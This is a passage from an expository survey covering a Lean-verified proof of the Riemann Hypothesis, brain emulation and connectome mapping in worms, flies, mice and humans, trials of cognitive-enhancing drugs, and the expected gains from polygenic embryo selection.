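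It took a day to establish that the proof was correct, although nobody could have read it all in that time. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes four checks. First, the hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined the statement, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof. Second, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Third, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Fourth, several separate proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the whole argument. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

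*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) documents one such set of checks, which Sutherland ran with Claude's help. All 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German news report from November 22, pointed out that nobody yet understood the proof. Mathematicians can already rely on the theorem, but they still have to work out which ideas make the proof work.

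## 2009 to 2026: brain simulation and connectomics

Researchers simulating brains also had access to the faster computers that helped machine learning, and some expected quick results. In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, told a conference in Oxford that scientists could build a detailed working model of a human brain within ten years. By late 2026 nobody had built a faithful model of even a worm's brain. The models mainly lacked measurements of real brains, which were harder to get than computing power.

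### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram had founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL in 2005 to simulate pieces of rat cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Nobody had mapped the wiring of such a piece, so the project had to infer it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the method, which amounts to four steps:

1. Place cell bodies of 60 types in a virtual block of tissue, at the densities that experiments have found.
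2. Give each cell a branching shape based on real neurons, and adjust its ion channels (the pores that carry electric current) until it fires as recorded cells do.
3. Put a synapse wherever the output branch of one cell passes close enough to an input branch of another.
4. Delete synapses until their density matches the measured density.

The resulting model covered 36 cubic millimetres and had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of living tissue, and the model reproduced the results of some experiments in which scientists had switched off selected cells. The project ended in 2024.

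The European Union funded a larger effort, the Human Brain Project, from 2013 to 2023. Markram and others had proposed it as a way to simulate the whole human brain. Its planned budget was about €1 billion, but it received roughly €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised its narrow aims and its management. New leaders took over in 2015 and put more emphasis on shared tools. The project delivered detailed brain atlases, computers with brain-inspired chips and an online research platform called EBRAINS, but it did not simulate a whole human brain.

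Many critics thought both projects had started simulating before they had the data. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that Blue Brain's method produced a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense", without a direct map of which cell connects to which. A model that is accurate only on average does not copy any particular brain, because two brains with the same density of synapses can hold different memories.

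A second objection, which applies to almost every model in this field, is that different settings can produce the same output, so a match with recordings does not prove that the settings are right. For example, a neuron that receives a total input of 30 units could have 10 synapses of strength 3 or 30 synapses of strength 1, and a recording of the total would be the same in both cases. But if an injury removed five synapses, the input would fall to 15 in the first case and 25 in the second.

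The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, built a model of mouse visual cortex and tuned its roughly 230,000 simulated neurons to fire at the rates recorded in mice. A later study found that the model did not match a different measurement, the flow of current through the layers of the cortex. To match it, the researchers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

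### The worm

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* for forty years, but other parts needed to emulate it are still missing. John White and colleagues spent some fifteen years mapping its 302 neurons by photographing thin slices and tracing cells across the prints with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Their map combined slices from several animals, but other groups have since mapped about ten individual worms.

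Like any connectome, the worm's map lacks the numbers that a working model needs. The worm also makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift between cells not connected by a synapse. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, partly because of this signalling outside the synapses.

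According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can vary between worms of the same age, although the neurons that touch each other are largely the same. Nobody knows how much of this variation a model has to capture.

OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that started in 2011, tried to simulate the worm C. elegans from its ion channels up to its muscles. The simulated worm can crawl. But scientists had measured only a small subset of the real worm's ion channels, so the project had to borrow values from other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm gets no sensory feedback from its movements. It also does not seek out food by smell, find a comfortable temperature or learn.

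BAAIWorm, a worm simulation that a Chinese team published in 2024, has neurons that control a body with 96 muscles. The body moves through simulated fluid, and what the worm senses affects what its neurons do next. It follows a chemical trail in a zigzag, much as a real worm does. When the team removed the synapses, gap junctions or neurons' branches from the model, the worm no longer moved forward properly.

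BAAIWorm includes only 136 of the 302 neurons and one main behaviour. The team checked the electrical properties of five neurons against recordings and assigned values to the rest by grouping them with similar cells. It then chose synaptic strengths that reproduced recorded activity across the network, so the match with that activity is weak evidence that the strengths are correct, for the same reason as in the 30-unit example.

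More recordings would help, but the worm is awkward to record from because it bends and swings its head as it crawls. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons at once, for a matter of minutes. Quilee Simeon and colleagues estimated in 2024 how much more data a purely predictive model would need. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the next moments of activity. The predictions held up for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds, or 14 seconds. In their best-scaling type of network, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57:

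error ∝ D^(−0.65)

where D is the amount of data. Suppose that the length of a good prediction grows as the error shrinks. Going from 20 steps to 180, or about two minutes, then requires a ninefold smaller error and 9^(1/0.65), or roughly 30, times as much data. That comes to about 8,400 worms. This is a scaling law like those for language models, but every extra data point has to come from a living animal under a microscope.

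### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Machine learning made this possible by tracing the cells automatically, and correcting the errors took 33 person-years. In a 2018 project, people reconstructed 120 neurons from the same brain at an average of 11.2 hours each. At that rate the whole brain would have taken nearly 800 person-years.

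Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model the same year. They used one of the simplest descriptions of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire:

dV/dt = (V_rest − V + I) / τ

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value, I is the input from other neurons and τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. When V crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and V resets. If the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest and τ is 20 milliseconds, a steady input of 5 millivolts never raises V to the threshold, so the neuron does not fire. An input of 10 millivolts raises V to the threshold in 24 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 41 times a second. An input of 20 millivolts makes it fire about 116 times a second.

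Each spike changes the input of the neurons that receive it by

W × (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1)

The connectome supplies the number of synapses. The sign depends on whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits others, which another machine learning system had predicted from the microscope images. W is the same for every synapse in the brain and was the only number the team had to fit. They set it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum.

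They then tested the model on feeding and antenna grooming. They activated or silenced particular neurons in the model and compared the downstream effects with results from real flies. In those flies, they or earlier researchers had recorded the corresponding neurons, or switched them on and off with light or genetic tools. The model's predictions were correct in 91% of 164 comparisons. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, which experiments supported.

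Surprisingly, one fitted number was enough. In these circuits, at least, the wiring seems to contain most of the information about which neurons affect which. But these are well-studied reflexes, and predicting whether a neuron matters for a reflex takes less detail than predicting exactly when it fires. The model has no gap junctions, almost no chemical modulation and no learning. Its neurons are also silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. Schons compares the result to modelling a bird's wingbeat in constant wind.

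Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system, relying less on wiring data and more on fitting. Their model has about 45,000 neurons in 721 repeating columns, each of which handles one part of the field of view. The connectome determined which neurons connect to each other. The team used gradient descent to fit the unknown parameters, such as the response time of each cell type and the strength of a synapse between two types. They showed the model scenes from an animated film and adjusted these parameters until a second, small network could read the direction and speed of movement from the activity of the model's neurons.

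The team trained the model on the film and the known movement in each scene, not on recordings of fly neurons, so the recordings were a fair test. The model reproduced several known facts about the fly. Some of its cells responded to light and others to dark, and T4 and T5, the two cell types that detect movement in a real fly, responded to particular directions. When the team scrambled the wiring or the signs of the synapses, the model performed much worse. A connectome can therefore make up for missing recordings when researchers know what a circuit is for, but the task of a whole brain is much harder to name.

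Neither model had a body. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks and grooms, controlled by a brain model with about 139,000 neurons, according to Nexithon Technologies' article *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The fly cannot form memories, because nothing in the model changes its synapses. The article credits it with 91% behavioural accuracy, but that score belongs to Shiu's 2024 model, which was tested on neurons and reflexes without a body. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), discloses that Shiu, a co-author of the report, owns shares in Eon.

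Lifelike movement is also weak evidence about the brain controlling it. Other groups have built detailed simulated flies that walk and fly using ordinary artificial neural networks trained to imitate the trajectories of real flies. An experimenter would have to show that removing particular neurons disrupts the movement as it would in a real fly before crediting the connectome.

The wiring data kept improving in the second half of 2026. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, on which Google and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had worked for ten years. The cord is the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord and contains many of the neurons that move the legs and wings. With both in one map, a model can now run from the eye to the muscles without joining maps of different flies. In September, BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain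 after ten-year project* reported that hobbyists were training simulated fly brains on this map to play *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. These projects show how accessible the data have become, but there is no real fly behavior to compare their results with.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest densely mapped piece of its brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025. It makes up about 0.2% of the brain and contains some 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected only about 1,700 of the neurons' output branches, so most of the map still contains tracing errors.

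Before killing the mouse whose brain tissue they mapped, the MICrONS researchers showed it films and recorded about 75,000 of its neurons over nearly 20 hours. They could then match the neurons' responses to their wiring. Such paired data are rare, and researchers would need them to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google is doing the same for the whole brain of a zebrafish larva. The team has recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish and scanned the same animal, and Schons expected the connectome in 2026.

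Eric Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex to predict how each neuron would respond to a film, given where the mouse was looking and how fast it was running. It predicted responses to new films well. The team then reused a core trained on eight mice for other mice, retraining only the outer parts. The resulting models were more accurate than models trained on one mouse alone. The network uses no wiring map, so it simulates the cortex but does not emulate it.

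A Stanford project from November 2026 also starts with training data, which scientists plan to collect over the next five years and use to train a model of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes the plan and notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

The main obstacles to mapping the rest of the mouse brain are scale and money. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme of 11 projects, one of which aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of the brain. Another large project in the programme, led by Harvard, seems to have lost funding when the agency changed its priorities in 2025, though the technical work continued.

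### Scanning a human brain

The same arithmetic gives the effort for a human brain. A modern electron microscope with 91 beams can image about 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, allowing for downtime. Tracing the thinnest fibres takes voxels about 10 nanometres wide, so a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 of them. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres has 5 × 10^17 voxels, and

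5 × 10^17 / (2 × 10^8 per second) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds

which is about 80 years for one microscope, or four years for twenty. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger.

An alternative is expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water until the synapses are large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. In 2025 one team enlarged mouse cortex about 16 times in each direction and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace the neurons. Faster light microscopes do not yet resolve enough detail. The table gives the time each method would take with a single microscope, calculated from speeds that Zanichelli and colleagues report.

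| Method | Million voxels per second | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 200 | 80 years | 190,000 years |
| Expansion with a standard light microscope | 17 | 370 years | 890,000 years |
| Expansion with the fastest light microscopes, if they reach the same detail | 946 | 7 years | 16,000 years |

Imaging a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost $10 billion to $190 billion, and maintenance would at least double that. The hypothetical method in the last row would need 16,000 microscopes to finish in one year. Comparable instruments cost $175,000 to $250,000 today, so the microscopes would cost $3 billion to $4 billion in total.

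Expansion microscopy also shows molecules that electron microscopy misses. Electron images show a synapse's shape but not its receptors, which partly determine its strength. Fluorescent labels can mark these molecules, but a microscope can distinguish only a few colours at once. If a model needed data on 20 kinds of molecule and each pass could show four, technicians would have to stain and image the whole brain five times.

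The raw images of a human brain would fill between 1 and 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), depending on the brain's size and whether each voxel takes one byte or two. Machine-learning compression software has shrunk such images by a factor of up to 128 while leaving them clear enough to trace neurons. At that ratio, 2.4 zettabytes would shrink to about 19 million terabytes.

Until recently, correcting errors in the traced neurons was a bigger obstacle than imaging. For a cubic millimetre of human cortex published in 2024, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that pace, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years. This estimate is probably too low, because the sample was a slab 0.17 millimetres thick that cut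 off most of each cell's branches. A complete mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, which reduces this work by a factor of about 80, according to Schons. Tracing software often breaks a neuron into fragments. PATHFINDER proposes ways to join them and scores each result by how much it looks like a real neuron, which it learned to judge from thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. The non-profit E11 Bio addresses the same problem by making each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, so that software can recognise two distant pieces of one cell by their colours.

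These methods have reduced the expected time and cost of mapping the mouse brain. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. Dividing the proofreading cost by 80 gives $90 million to $260 million. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million to a few hundred million dollars could be enough.

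Even after an 80-fold reduction, proofreading a human brain would take nearly two million person-years, so the work would have to become almost fully automatic, which Schons expects to happen fairly soon. Extrapolating from the mouse at today's prices still puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion and each later one at tens of billions. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for small animals, but it would have to fall to about one cent to map a human brain for $1 billion.

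### Running a human brain

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. It ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed. The researchers had no connectome, so they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of a team member's brain, though MRI cannot show individual cells. They also used far fewer synapses than a real brain has. The experiment showed that such a network fits on existing computers, but it is weak evidence of how a human brain behaves.

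The processors spent most of their time waiting for messages from one another. Memory is the other main constraint, because a computer has to store the state of every synapse, and the human cortex alone has about 164 trillion. At 16 bytes each, they would take up 2.6 petabytes, or 2,600 terabytes, while the most advanced chips in 2025 held 0.288 terabytes each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the total requirement at 1 to 3 petabytes and about 10^19 operations a second, which lies between the 2008 roadmap's figures for levels 4 and 5.

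Schons estimates that this would take about 20,000 graphics processors, even with very simple neurons. If each rented for $2 an hour, a single emulated person would cost $40,000 an hour. Large AI companies already own many more chips than that, so hardware would not prevent a first emulation, but it would make a large population of them very expensive. Better software could lower the price. Most synapses are idle at any given moment, and a program can skip them until a spike arrives, though it still has to keep their state in memory.

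Running an emulation much faster than a person is harder. Detailed models typically advance in steps of about 0.1 milliseconds, and neighbouring neurons must exchange signals after each step or every few steps. At 1,000 times human speed, the figure in Salamon and Shulman's plan for emulated safety researchers, each step would have to finish in 100 nanoseconds. Light travels 30 metres in that time, and a message between two machines in a data centre usually takes ten times as long. At Bostrom's figure of 100,000 times, light would cover only 30 centimetres per step. An emulation that fast would need a much more compact kind of computer, or a model that simulates each neuron in less detail.

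### How synapses change

A brain also rewires itself as it works. Some synapses strengthen or weaken within minutes, and neurons grow and retract branches over days or weeks. The worm and fly models above leave this out. An emulation with fixed synapses might respond normally for a few seconds or minutes, but it could not form lasting memories.

Scientists have good descriptions of how synapses change under particular patterns of stimulation in the laboratory, but they do not know whether the same rules hold during normal life, when hormones, sleep and stress all affect learning. Small errors in a model's rules would matter because they accumulate. If a rule strengthened certain synapses by an extra 1% each day, they would be 2.7 times too strong after a hundred days. Real brains have mechanisms that counteract such drift, but a model would have to reproduce those correctly too.

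A detailed scan destroys the tissue, so even with a better microscope it shows each synapse only once and can't show how that synapse changes. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers still mostly can't follow such changes reliably in living brains. One substitute is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them in a chosen way, preserve them after a chosen time and examine the result. Each sample takes a month or more to grow and gives one measurement. At an assumed $100 per sample, a million measurements would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs. The rules for how synapses change are probably similar from person to person, so researchers might have to pay for most of these measurements only once, whereas each new brain needs its own scan.

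### What AI speeds up

Machine learning has made the digital steps of brain emulation much cheaper. It traces neurons, corrects the tracing, compresses the images and predicts a synapse's neurotransmitter from its shape. Gradient descent can also fit a model's unknown parameters, as it did for the fly's visual system. Coding agents may make the simulation software cheaper to develop.

The remaining work is mostly physical. People or robots must preserve the brain, cut it, stain it and put it under a microscope. A human brain cut into blocks of one cubic millimetre makes 1.2 million pieces, and expanding them 16 times in each direction turns 1.2 litres of tissue into about 5,000 litres of gel. One expansion protocol takes four to five days from preservation to imaging. Software can't make the gel set faster, although many blocks can be processed in parallel.

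Recording from living brains is the hardest step to scale. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can follow single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest mouse recordings sample a million neurons about twice a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second, fast enough to follow most spikes, would produce 7,000 times as much data. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think the only option for mammals is to study small animals and learn how to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules. No one knows yet whether that will work.

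Schons expects convincing emulations of a fly or a fish larva within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions, but allows that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because a delay at any one of dozens of dependent steps holds up the rest. An Allen Institute article from May 2026 gives the same range for the small animals and puts a human emulation a few decades away, but it isn't independent support because it describes the report that Schons led and an institute researcher co-wrote.

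## 2014 to 2026: cognitive drugs and embryo selection

Biological enhancement needed fewer new tools than brain emulation did. By 2014, doctors already prescribed cognitive drugs and IVF clinics tested embryos for some diseases, but researchers were unsure how much either could do for a healthy person. By 2026 they had much better estimates, and most of the estimated effects were small.

### Trials of cognitive drugs

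Modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, produced the most encouraging early result. In *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (2015), Ruairidh Battleday and Anna-Katharine Brem reviewed 24 studies. Most of the studies that used simple tests found that the drug improved executive function, which covers skills such as planning and resisting impulses. Only half found that it improved attention, learning or memory, and a few found that it made people worse at coming up with varied ideas.

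Studies with longer and more complex tests found improvements more consistently. Battleday and Brem considered many of the simple tests a poor guide because psychologists had designed them to detect problems in patients. A healthy person may get nearly full marks on such a test without any drug, which leaves little room for improvement.

In the University of Oxford's *Review of ‘smart drug’ shows modafinil does enhance cognition* (2015), Guy Goodwin, then president of a European society for the study of psychiatric drugs, called modafinil "the first real example of a 'smart drug'". But the review mostly counted how many studies found an improvement, which gives little indication of how large the improvement was.

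Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, estimated the size by combining 47 studies of single doses in healthy, rested adults. They put the results of different tests on a common scale:

effect = (average score on the drug − average score on placebo) / standard deviation of the scores

For example, if people on placebo recall 10 words from a list, with a standard deviation of 3, an effect of 0.43 means people on the drug recall about 11.3.

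| Drug | Studies | Overall effect (95% confidence interval) | Abilities that clearly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | Updating of working memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), resisting impulses (0.27) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | None |

On a test with a standard deviation of 15, like an IQ test, the overall effects would be about 2 points for modafinil and 3 for methylphenidate. This conversion only shows the size of the effects, since the studies tested separate abilities over a few hours and did not measure lasting changes in IQ.

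Even these figures may be too high, because another 22 papers, many of which had found no effect, did not report their data in a usable form. Modafinil's estimated benefit for working memory comes from five studies and is sensitive to the removal of single results, and Battleday and Brem had found no such benefit.

Roberts and colleagues' best estimate of the effect on cognition is the same for dextroamphetamine as for methylphenidate. The dextroamphetamine estimate is compatible with zero only because it is more uncertain. They concluded that dextroamphetamine does not improve cognition and that researchers could probably stop considering it, which is a firmer conclusion than their data support.

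Better recall or attention might not help with difficult work. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 40 healthy people aged 18 to 35. Each came to four sessions at least a week apart and took a different capsule at each one: 200 mg of modafinil, 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine or a placebo. The order varied, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which.

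Ninety minutes after taking the capsule, the participants started a series of tasks that included knapsack problems. Each problem showed 10 or 12 items with different weights and values, and participants had to pick the most valuable set that stayed within a weight limit. These problems are hard because the obvious method, taking the items with the best value per kilogram first, often fails. For example, with a limit of 10 kg, there might be one item that weighs 6 kg and is worth $13, and two that weigh 5 kg and are worth $10 each. The first item has the best value per kilogram, but taking it leaves no room for either of the others, which together are worth $20.

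Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. They worked harder on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, making six or seven more moves per problem. They spent almost as long on the easiest problems under methylphenidate as on the hardest ones under placebo. But all three drugs reduced the value gained per move, and the final selections were worth slightly less. Participants' first full knapsack also had less in common with the best one, which suggests they were searching less systematically.

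People who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. Bostrom and Sandberg had suspected in 2009 that many enhancers help the ablest people least, but in this experiment the drugs made those people less efficient. The experiment tested only 40 people on one task, so the result may not hold generally, but it is a bad sign for an approach meant to take people beyond the present human range.

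In a more recent trial, *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), 75 students studied four short texts for 35 minutes and took an exam on them a day later. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. The groups averaged 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 out of 72 points, and the differences were not statistically significant.

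The trial was too small to justify its title. The group that took the drug before the exam scored 3.1 points more than the placebo group, about a third of a standard deviation. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anything from about 2 points worse to 8 points better. An experiment of this design would need about 350 students per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, and this one had about 25. The result rules out a dramatic benefit but is consistent with the modest one that Roberts and colleagues found.

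Demand has grown anyway. *Beyond attention*, a paper on methylphenidate and dishonesty, cites a global survey in which 14% of people had taken such drugs to improve their performance in the past year, up from 5% in 2015. Yet *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 review, still considered it uncertain whether smart drugs improve executive functions. Bostrom and Sandberg had expected research to produce stronger drugs, but the drugs in these trials are much the same as the ones students were taking in 2008.

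Brain implants have advanced faster, but so far they restore lost abilities. Cochlear implants let many deaf people understand speech. In 2023 a Stanford team used electrodes in a paralysed woman's brain to turn her attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. In 2024 Neuralink put its first human implant into a paralysed man, who learned to move a computer cursor by thought. These devices can transform a patient's life, but a healthy person can already speak and use a computer without surgery. This fits Bostrom's doubt that implants would add much for people whose eyes, ears and hands work well.

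### Better polygenic scores

Embryo selection depends on how well a polygenic score predicts the trait, and scores for cognitive ability improved greatly. In 2014 Bostrom cited a figure of 2.5% for the share of variance they explained. That share rose to about 5% by 2018 and later to about 10%, mostly because samples grew. In 2008 a genetic study of cognition might include fewer than 10,000 people, while a 2018 study of cognition and education had over a million.

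In 2026 employees of Herasight, an American company that screens embryos, published results for a score that predicted 16.4% of the variance. They used the UK Biobank, a database of genetic and health information on British volunteers, and describe their method only in outline:

1. Calculate many versions of the results of 11 cognitive tests, and keep the version of each that shows the strongest genetic signal.
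2. Use a neural network to estimate missing test results from other information about the volunteers.
3. Look for genetic variants that accompany higher results, and combine the findings with published studies of related traits.
4. Give each variant a weight, using what biologists know about its likely function, and add up the weighted variants to get a person's score.

The researchers then tested the score on volunteers left out of the earlier steps. The 16.4% figure is for a 13-question test of verbal and numerical reasoning that takes only a few minutes.

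### Why siblings matter

A polygenic score can predict differences between strangers for reasons that don't help in choosing an embryo. For example, a genetic variant might have no effect on the brain but be common in a region with good schools. People who carry it will do better on tests, so the variant will raise their polygenic scores. But a couple's embryos would all grow up in the same family, near the same schools, so choosing the one with the variant would make no difference.

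Comparing siblings removes most of this problem. Siblings share their parents and usually their home, but each inherits a random mix of the parents' genetic variants. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to do better on tests, family background cannot be the reason.

Lin (2026), in *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, describes a King's College London study that made this comparison with 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins. Among unrelated young adults, a polygenic score one standard deviation higher was associated with intelligence 0.30 standard deviations higher. Between twins, the difference was 0.15. For height, the figure fell much less, from 0.61 to 0.53.

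Across cognitive and educational traits, the within-family effect averaged 57% of the effect among unrelated people. When the researchers adjusted for parents' education, jobs and income, this figure rose to 78%, so much of the difference seems to reflect social advantage. Lin argues that the family component is still useful for predicting how unrelated people will do. A school could use it, for example, to identify pupils who may struggle with reading. But Lin acknowledges that the within-family effect is the relevant one for embryo selection.

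Herasight's score lost much less. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, the effect fell from 0.406 to 0.355, so 88% of it remained. Among 736 pairs of American children, it fell from 0.380 to 0.363.

These figures understate the effect on ability itself, because a short test measures ability imprecisely. When people took the British test twice, their results had a correlation of only 0.607. The standard correction divides the effect by the square root of that number:

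0.355 / √0.607 ≈ 0.456

The same correction gives about 0.41 for the American children, who took a longer set of tests. Combining the two estimates gives 0.45. If one sibling's score is a standard deviation higher, that sibling's underlying ability should therefore be 0.45 standard deviations, or about 7 IQ points, higher on average. The correction is reasonable here because an embryo's genes affect the future person's ability but not their luck on one short test.

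Chance alone probably can't explain why Herasight's result differs so much from the King's College result. Differences between the samples may be part of the reason. The twins are broadly representative of families in England and Wales, whereas UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and better educated than average. Herasight's employees argue that this bias would make their sibling estimate too low, if anything. They also report a similar pattern for a score they built from public data, so their choice of variants doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

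The stronger reasons for caution are that everyone who wrote the Herasight paper works for the company and owns shares in it, and that they did not disclose the full algorithm or the weights, so nobody outside the company can check the 16.4%. All three reviewers at first asked for the details. When the company refused, two accepted its reasons and the third strongly recommended rejection. The editor published the paper but acknowledged that readers could not verify the score's accuracy. The public-data score makes the general argument more credible but does not confirm how good the commercial score is.

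### The gain from ten embryos

The within-family effect can go straight into the formula from Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 study. With 0.71 (√½) for the smaller spread among siblings and 1.54 for the best of ten embryos, the expected gain is

0.45 × 0.71 × 1.54 × 15 ≈ 7 IQ points

The table repeats the calculation with other figures for the within-family effect. Two come from geneticist Sasha Gusev's critique *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which gives them as shares of variance. The effect is the square root of that share.

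| Basis of the estimate | Within-family effect | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| King's College twins as young adults | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| Older score that predicts 4.9% of variance | 0.22 | 3.6 |
| Herasight's score, uncorrected test results | 0.355 | 5.8 |
| Gusev's upper limit, 14% of variance | 0.37 | 6.1 |
| Herasight's score, corrected for test error | 0.45 | 7.4 |

Herasight's uncorrected result is just below the limit that Gusev set for any score of this kind. The corrected result is above it, but Gusev's limit is also based on imperfect tests. If those tests were about as reliable as the British one, the same correction would raise the limit to nearly 8 points. Herasight and Gusev therefore disagree less about what is possible than about whether 6 or 7 points is worth having and whether Herasight is already that close to the limit.

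Gusev calls the gain small and points out that one person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Parents would therefore find the gain hard to notice. It could still have value, because testing errors average out over many people, while a real difference in ability would remain.

Karavani and colleagues had similarly concluded in 2019 that selecting embryos for traits of this kind has limited use. They calculated the gains using the theory that animal breeders use and, according to Gusev, confirmed them with data from large families. They also found that the gain rises only slowly with the number of embryos. Better scores have since increased the gain parents can expect from ten embryos, but it still rises slowly as embryos are added.

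The 7-point gain also depends on the chosen embryo becoming a child. If each embryo has an even chance of leading to a birth, and the parents try them in order of predicted score until one does, the expected gain falls from 7.4 points to about 5.4. With five embryos, a more typical number, the gain is 5.6 points before accounting for embryos that don't lead to a birth.

Ancestry also matters, because most of the genetic data come from people of European descent. In the American sample, Herasight's score kept 66% of its effect among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children, though the second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 136 children. If the same reductions held between siblings, the gain from ten embryos would be 4 to 5 points.

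Measured effects on people's lives are smaller still. The best of ten embryos should score about 1.1 standard deviations above its siblings' average. In Herasight's sibling data, that difference is associated with about a sixth of a standard deviation more education and a ninth of a standard deviation more family income. The company found no significant effect on happiness.

Selecting for one trait can also change others. Gusev calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for education could raise the risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4, for example from 1% to 1.4%. Herasight's employees found no significant harmful associations between their intelligence score and 20 psychological traits in American children. But the study compared children from different families, and they were only nine or ten, an age when bipolar disorder has rarely appeared. The result is reassuring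 about common childhood problems but is little evidence about rare adult ones.

### What companies sell

*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a blog post by a customer of two of the companies it covers, traces how the market developed. In 2021 Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score, and in 2023 Orchid entered the market. Both offered to lower the risk of disease but refused to predict traits such as height or intelligence. In 2025 two other companies, Nucleus and Herasight, began to offer those predictions.

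Herasight advertised a gain of about 6 IQ points from five embryos and 9 from twenty. These figures are consistent with its published score, for which the formula gives 5.6 and 8.9. Nucleus claimed a gain of about one point. The blog post gave prices of $9,249 for Nucleus, $53,250 for Herasight, and $3,250 for five embryos at Genomic Prediction. These prices exclude IVF, which costs about $15,000 per cycle in the United States.

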